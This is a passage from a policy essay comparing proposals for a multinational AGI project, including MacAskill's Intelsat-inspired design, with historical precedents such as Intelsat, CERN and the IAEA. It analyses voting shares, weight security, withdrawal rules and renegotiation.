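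The Centre for Future Generations claims that partnerships with trusted countries outside the EU could speed up the adoption of responsible AI practices worldwide. That would be step 5 on the scale, where outsiders adopt a project's norms. The claim depends on other countries wanting to copy Europe's methods. They might if the methods made AI more reliable with few drawbacks, but a developer in the United States or China would have no reason to accept a method that slowed it down. The plan also depends on members continuing to pay for a laboratory whose results helped some countries' companies more than others', which Euratom's members were unwilling to do.

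The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) makes a related case for a partnership of middle powers. It argues that many industries will not use AI widely until they can rely on and control it, and that countries with strong courts and data protection are well placed to meet this demand. It cites both CERN and Airbus as precedents. If the argument is right, such a partnership could survive without the most capable model, but it would then have less influence over the states that had it.

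### Intelsat, from 1964 to 2001

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, prefers a precedent from commercial technology. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the history of the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat), which built the first global communications satellite system.

In the early 1960s the United States led the world in satellite communications and could have built a global system alone. But the Kennedy administration wanted a quick success in the space race and wanted to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did. It also feared that the telephone company AT&T would build a private system that served only rich countries. In August 1962 Congress created a company, COMSAT, to set up a global system with other nations. Even if the United States had built the system alone, other governments would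 have had to agree on radio frequencies and allow ground stations on their territory.

The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed interim agreements two years later. The US government had kept the group small because it expected that the Soviet Union would delay talks at the United Nations and that developing countries would demand one vote each. The Europeans considered building a rival system, found that they lacked the technology, and negotiated as a group instead.

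Each member's votes depended on how much it was expected to use the satellites. The United States began with about 60% of the votes, partly because long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, counted as well as international ones. The rules capped the total votes of later members so that the American share could never fall below 50.5%. But on fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could not block them indefinitely. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

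COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. Members shared the returns on their investment and had free access to inventions and technical data. Contracts were to go to members in proportion to their investment, but only if their companies offered competitive price and quality. This rule was looser than the "fair return" rule that European space programmes later adopted. The first satellite was launched in April 1965, and by 1969 the system covered every inhabited continent.

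Intelsat's interim agreements obliged the United States to call a conference to negotiate permanent agreements. Talks began in February 1969, and delegates settled the text in May 1971 after Japan and Australia proposed a compromise. The permanent agreements took effect in February 1973. They limited the United States to 40% of the votes, however much it used the system, and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979. They also gave members a way to set up separate satellite systems, which the interim agreements had not allowed.

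Members increasingly used that freedom. Intelsat faced competition from national satellites in the 1970s, regional systems in the 1980s and undersea fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, and its rules required it to charge the same prices in poor ones. The United States also had much less reason to support it after the Cold War ended. Its members privatised it in 2001.

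### What Intelsat left behind

Forethought concludes that states can jointly build a technology with commercial and strategic value, and that both the leader and its allies can gain. It does not claim that Intelsat led its members to cooperate on anything else, and it identifies no norm that outlasted Intelsat.

Some of Intelsat's rules spread. Inmarsat, which governments founded in 1979 to provide satellite communications for ships, also tied votes and investment to use. When Intelsat became a private company, a small organisation of governments remained to check that it kept serving poor and remote countries. The norm behind that duty predated Intelsat, since the United Nations General Assembly had declared in December 1961 that satellite communications should be available to all nations without discrimination. The more demanding rule, that there should be only one global system, was greatly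 weakened in the first renegotiation. Because others copied some of its rules, Intelsat belongs on step 3, like CERN.

The permanent agreements are better evidence that an institution can make a strong member keep its promises. The United States had promised to renegotiate, and it then gave up its majority even though it still led the field. However, the American negotiators had expected that lead to shrink and had agreed to renegotiate in exchange for control in the early years, giving up later influence they did not expect to keep.

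### A 52% share of the vote

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, adapts Intelsat's rules to AI. He calls the proposal his best guess and expects many details to be wrong.

The project would have nine founding members. Five would be the members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and the other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Other countries and large companies could buy shares later, and MacAskill would encourage China to do so. Members would stop training large models outside the project unless it gave them permission, and the project would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI.

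Votes would depend on shares. The United States would have 52%, and the other eight founders would have 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that did not attack members or train large models without permission. Later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones, such as when to release a model or which company should develop it, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

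If every share carries a vote, the possible coalitions do as follows:

| States in favour | Share of votes | Simple majority | Two-thirds of votes | Two-thirds of votes and six founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| United States and all other founders | 67% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| United States and all non-founders | 85% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
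| Everyone except the United States | 48% | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The United States would decide ordinary questions by itself. It could block any major decision, but to pass one it would need another 14.7 percentage points of the vote. That is a little under a third of the other members' votes, close to the proportion it needed in Intelsat. MacAskill's list of major decisions omits the budget but includes enforcing the treaty, so the United States could also block any action against itself.

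The draft treaty attached to MacAskill's proposal omits the requirement for six founders and sets only a two-thirds voting threshold. The United States could then outvote all the other founders with the help of later investors. Companies and individuals could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23%, or if it was still unsold, and those shares did not count towards the total, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and could take major decisions alone. A treaty would have to state which shares count, and would probably need to restore the founders' separate vote.

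MacAskill proposes physical and technical safeguards in addition to voting. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding states, and the leaders of all the founding states would have switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless six of them agreed. These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once it had AGI.

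He tentatively considers such a project the best feasible option, mainly because it could give democratic countries a temporary monopoly on AGI and keep any one of them from controlling it. He assumes that the members would keep their promises when it mattered most, or that the switches and encryption would force them to. He does not argue that running the project would make its members trust one another more.

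### Objections and replies

All three plans have to prevent theft of the weights. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that the US military kept its wartime atomic project secret although about 130,000 people worked on it. The public did not find out, but the Soviet Union had informants among the scientists, so the example is not reassuring. The encryption MacAskill proposes would protect stored weights better than a single safe would. But a computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it, so a host state might copy the weights while the model was in use. Switches that turn off the data centre would not disable a copy that had already been moved elsewhere.

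A second objection is that the leader does not need partners, which is why American cooperation with Britain on the bomb ended in 1946. Forethought replies that the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, citing ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, and TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chip maker. MacAskill suggests that these countries could threaten to withhold supplies. However, he leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join, which excludes the chip maker with the most leverage.

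Britain got only limited information in exchange for its uranium ore in 1948, which suggests that chip suppliers' leverage could also be limited. But chips need replacing every few years, so suppliers would keep some influence as long as the United States could not make its own.

Washington might also get what it needs without sharing control, as it did in Abu Dhabi through export licences. MacAskill thinks American leaders would be more willing to join if they expected AI to start improving itself very quickly, because other countries might then take extreme steps to avoid being left behind. But he thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as important in the way electricity was, so he does not expect the change of view that the project depends on.

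Critics also fear that a joint project would speed up a race. MacAskill wants training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. He thinks this would be worth it if the members got far enough ahead to slow down later, at the most dangerous stage. For that to work, the members would have to use their lead to slow down, and rivals would have to believe that they will.

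Countries outside the project would get a share of the profits in exchange for not competing. The project would reserve 10% of its shares for countries in good standing, with half divided equally and half by population. If every country qualified, China, with about 17% of the world's people, would receive roughly 0.9% of the shares. That stake could be worth a very large sum if AGI were as profitable as MacAskill expects, but China would have to give up an independent programme for it, and the project would have an American majority.

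A country that lost its good standing would also lose all AI-related trade with the members. In the earlier game-theory example, such a link could either protect or destroy cooperation. A government that had decided to train its own model would have nothing left to lose by breaking its other promises about AI.

### Whether inspection should come first

Some AI safety advocates reject the idea of a joint laboratory and want governments to push for an inspection agency instead, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. They argue that the world is short of enforcement, not research. They think any joint laboratory that governments agreed on would probably be one more developer, a few generations behind the leaders. A laboratory that replaced all the others, as MAGIC would, might make the world safer,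 but they think neither companies nor governments would accept it. They would start with a treaty against the most dangerous uses and kinds of AI, then appoint inspectors to check compliance.

The Future of Life Institute (2024), a campaigning organisation, proposed combining the two. An agency would monitor large computing sites, and only countries that accepted its checks could import large numbers of chips. A joint laboratory would train frontier models at one site and share them under the agency's supervision. This answers part of the objection, because countries would have something to gain from accepting inspection. But the plan needs the agreement of the states that control chip exports, above all the United States.

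Nuclear history gives some support to each side. The Acheson–Lilienthal group's argument for international ownership rather than inspection may also apply to data centres, which can switch from harmless to dangerous work without any visible change. But the Baruch Plan failed, while the United States and the Soviet Union later measured each other's nuclear tests. Inspectors also came before a treaty with clear prohibitions. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, eleven years before they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its inspectors now check compliance with that treaty.

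For rivals such as the United States and China, the cases favour joint testing and inspection over joint ownership, since both governments could learn from these without handing over a model. Close allies could do both, starting a joint research laboratory while negotiating inspections with other states, provided the laboratory did not try to get ahead of those talks by training ever larger models.

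### Choosing members and dividing votes

Most of the evidence supports starting with a few founders and setting clear terms for those who join later. Intelsat's small first group reached agreement in two years. Weber's coordination experiment also supports starting small and growing slowly. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that large and varied organisations last longer, which is a reason to let others in once the rules work.

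The choice of founders depends on what the project is for. The Five Eyes countries can already share secrets, so they could start quickly, but Kinne's treaty data suggest they would learn little new about one another. To build new trust, a group would have to include some states outside such alliances and begin with less sensitive work.

Late entry is also harder in AI than in astronomy or satellites. A country that joined Intelsat in 1970 got the same telephone service as a founder. If the founders of an AI project used its models to build better ones, a newcomer might never catch up. Each new member would also increase the number of people who could steal the models' weights.

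Equal votes suited CERN, a laboratory that no member could have afforded alone. Where one state is far stronger than the others, Intelsat's combination of weighted votes and a higher threshold for important decisions has the better record. It kept the United States in the organization while giving its allies some influence. Diplomats and policy-makers rejected low offers in LeVeck's experiment, which is a reason to give the minority more than nominal influence. The quarrel over the European fighter is a reason to agree beforehand how votes will change when a new state joins.

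A joint AI project might have to make decisions within hours if a model under test began to behave dangerously, which none of these bodies had to do. Members could allow any founder to order a short pause and require a majority to extend it, so that the project could respond before six governments had time to meet. However, one founder could use repeated pauses to bargain over something else.

### Access to the project and protection of the weights

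EuroHPC's practice of giving members computing time in proportion to what they pay is a good starting point, though members would still gain unequally. Training for countries with few engineers, modelled on CERN's, would narrow the gap.

The rules should also list the technical information that each member will receive. The wartime atomic partnership failed to do this for its most valuable information. Intelsat gave its members free access to inventions and data, which would be dangerous with frontier models, but members could use a model remotely on the project's computers without holding the weights. The project could then cut off a member that misused the model without affecting the others' access.

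Urenco's experience supports strict security limits on staff as well as on governments, since a single engineer took its centrifuge designs. The Centre for Future Generations recommends a two-level arrangement that would apply those limits only where needed and leave most researchers free to work together. That freedom matters for later cooperation, because separate national groups would lose the benefits that mixed teams brought in the football and cricket experiments.

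A gradual start would also help, as it did in the experiments with rising stakes. Members could wait to train a secret model together until hired attackers had tried and failed to break through their security. But even a long clean record would prove less than it did in those experiments, because a member could hide the theft of the weights.

### Leaving the project and changing its terms

The historical cases support making a project difficult to leave. An AI project could do this by dividing its data centres, power supply, security and research among several states, as ITER's members divided the manufacture of the reactor's parts. This arrangement would be harder to maintain than ITER's because most of the chips would come from a single industry and a rich member could buy its own chips.

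CERN's renewable agreement with Russia is a better model for expulsion than ITER's treaty. Sensible rules would make members forfeit their investment if they left and let the others suspend a member's access by a large majority. MacAskill's draft does not explain how a member could leave. Under any rule, a state that had copied the model's weights would lose only future versions by leaving, whereas leaving a satellite system meant losing the satellites.

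Finally, members must decide when to renegotiate. Intelsat's experience supports a short interim agreement with a fixed duty to reopen talks. Its interim agreement let members start quickly and correct the balance of power nine years later. The Coal and Steel Community's expiry date also supports a limited term, despite the risk that members will cheat near the end.

MacAskill would have members agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat may be a poor precedent for this delay, because everyone at its talks expected the American lead to shrink, and waiting therefore strengthened the other members. An American lead in AGI might grow instead, and Forethought acknowledges that the United States would then be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control. Five years after AGI, its partners might have nothing left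 to offer. They would do better to tie the talks to an earlier and more frequent event, such as each major purchase of chips, when the United States would still need their money, machines or consent.
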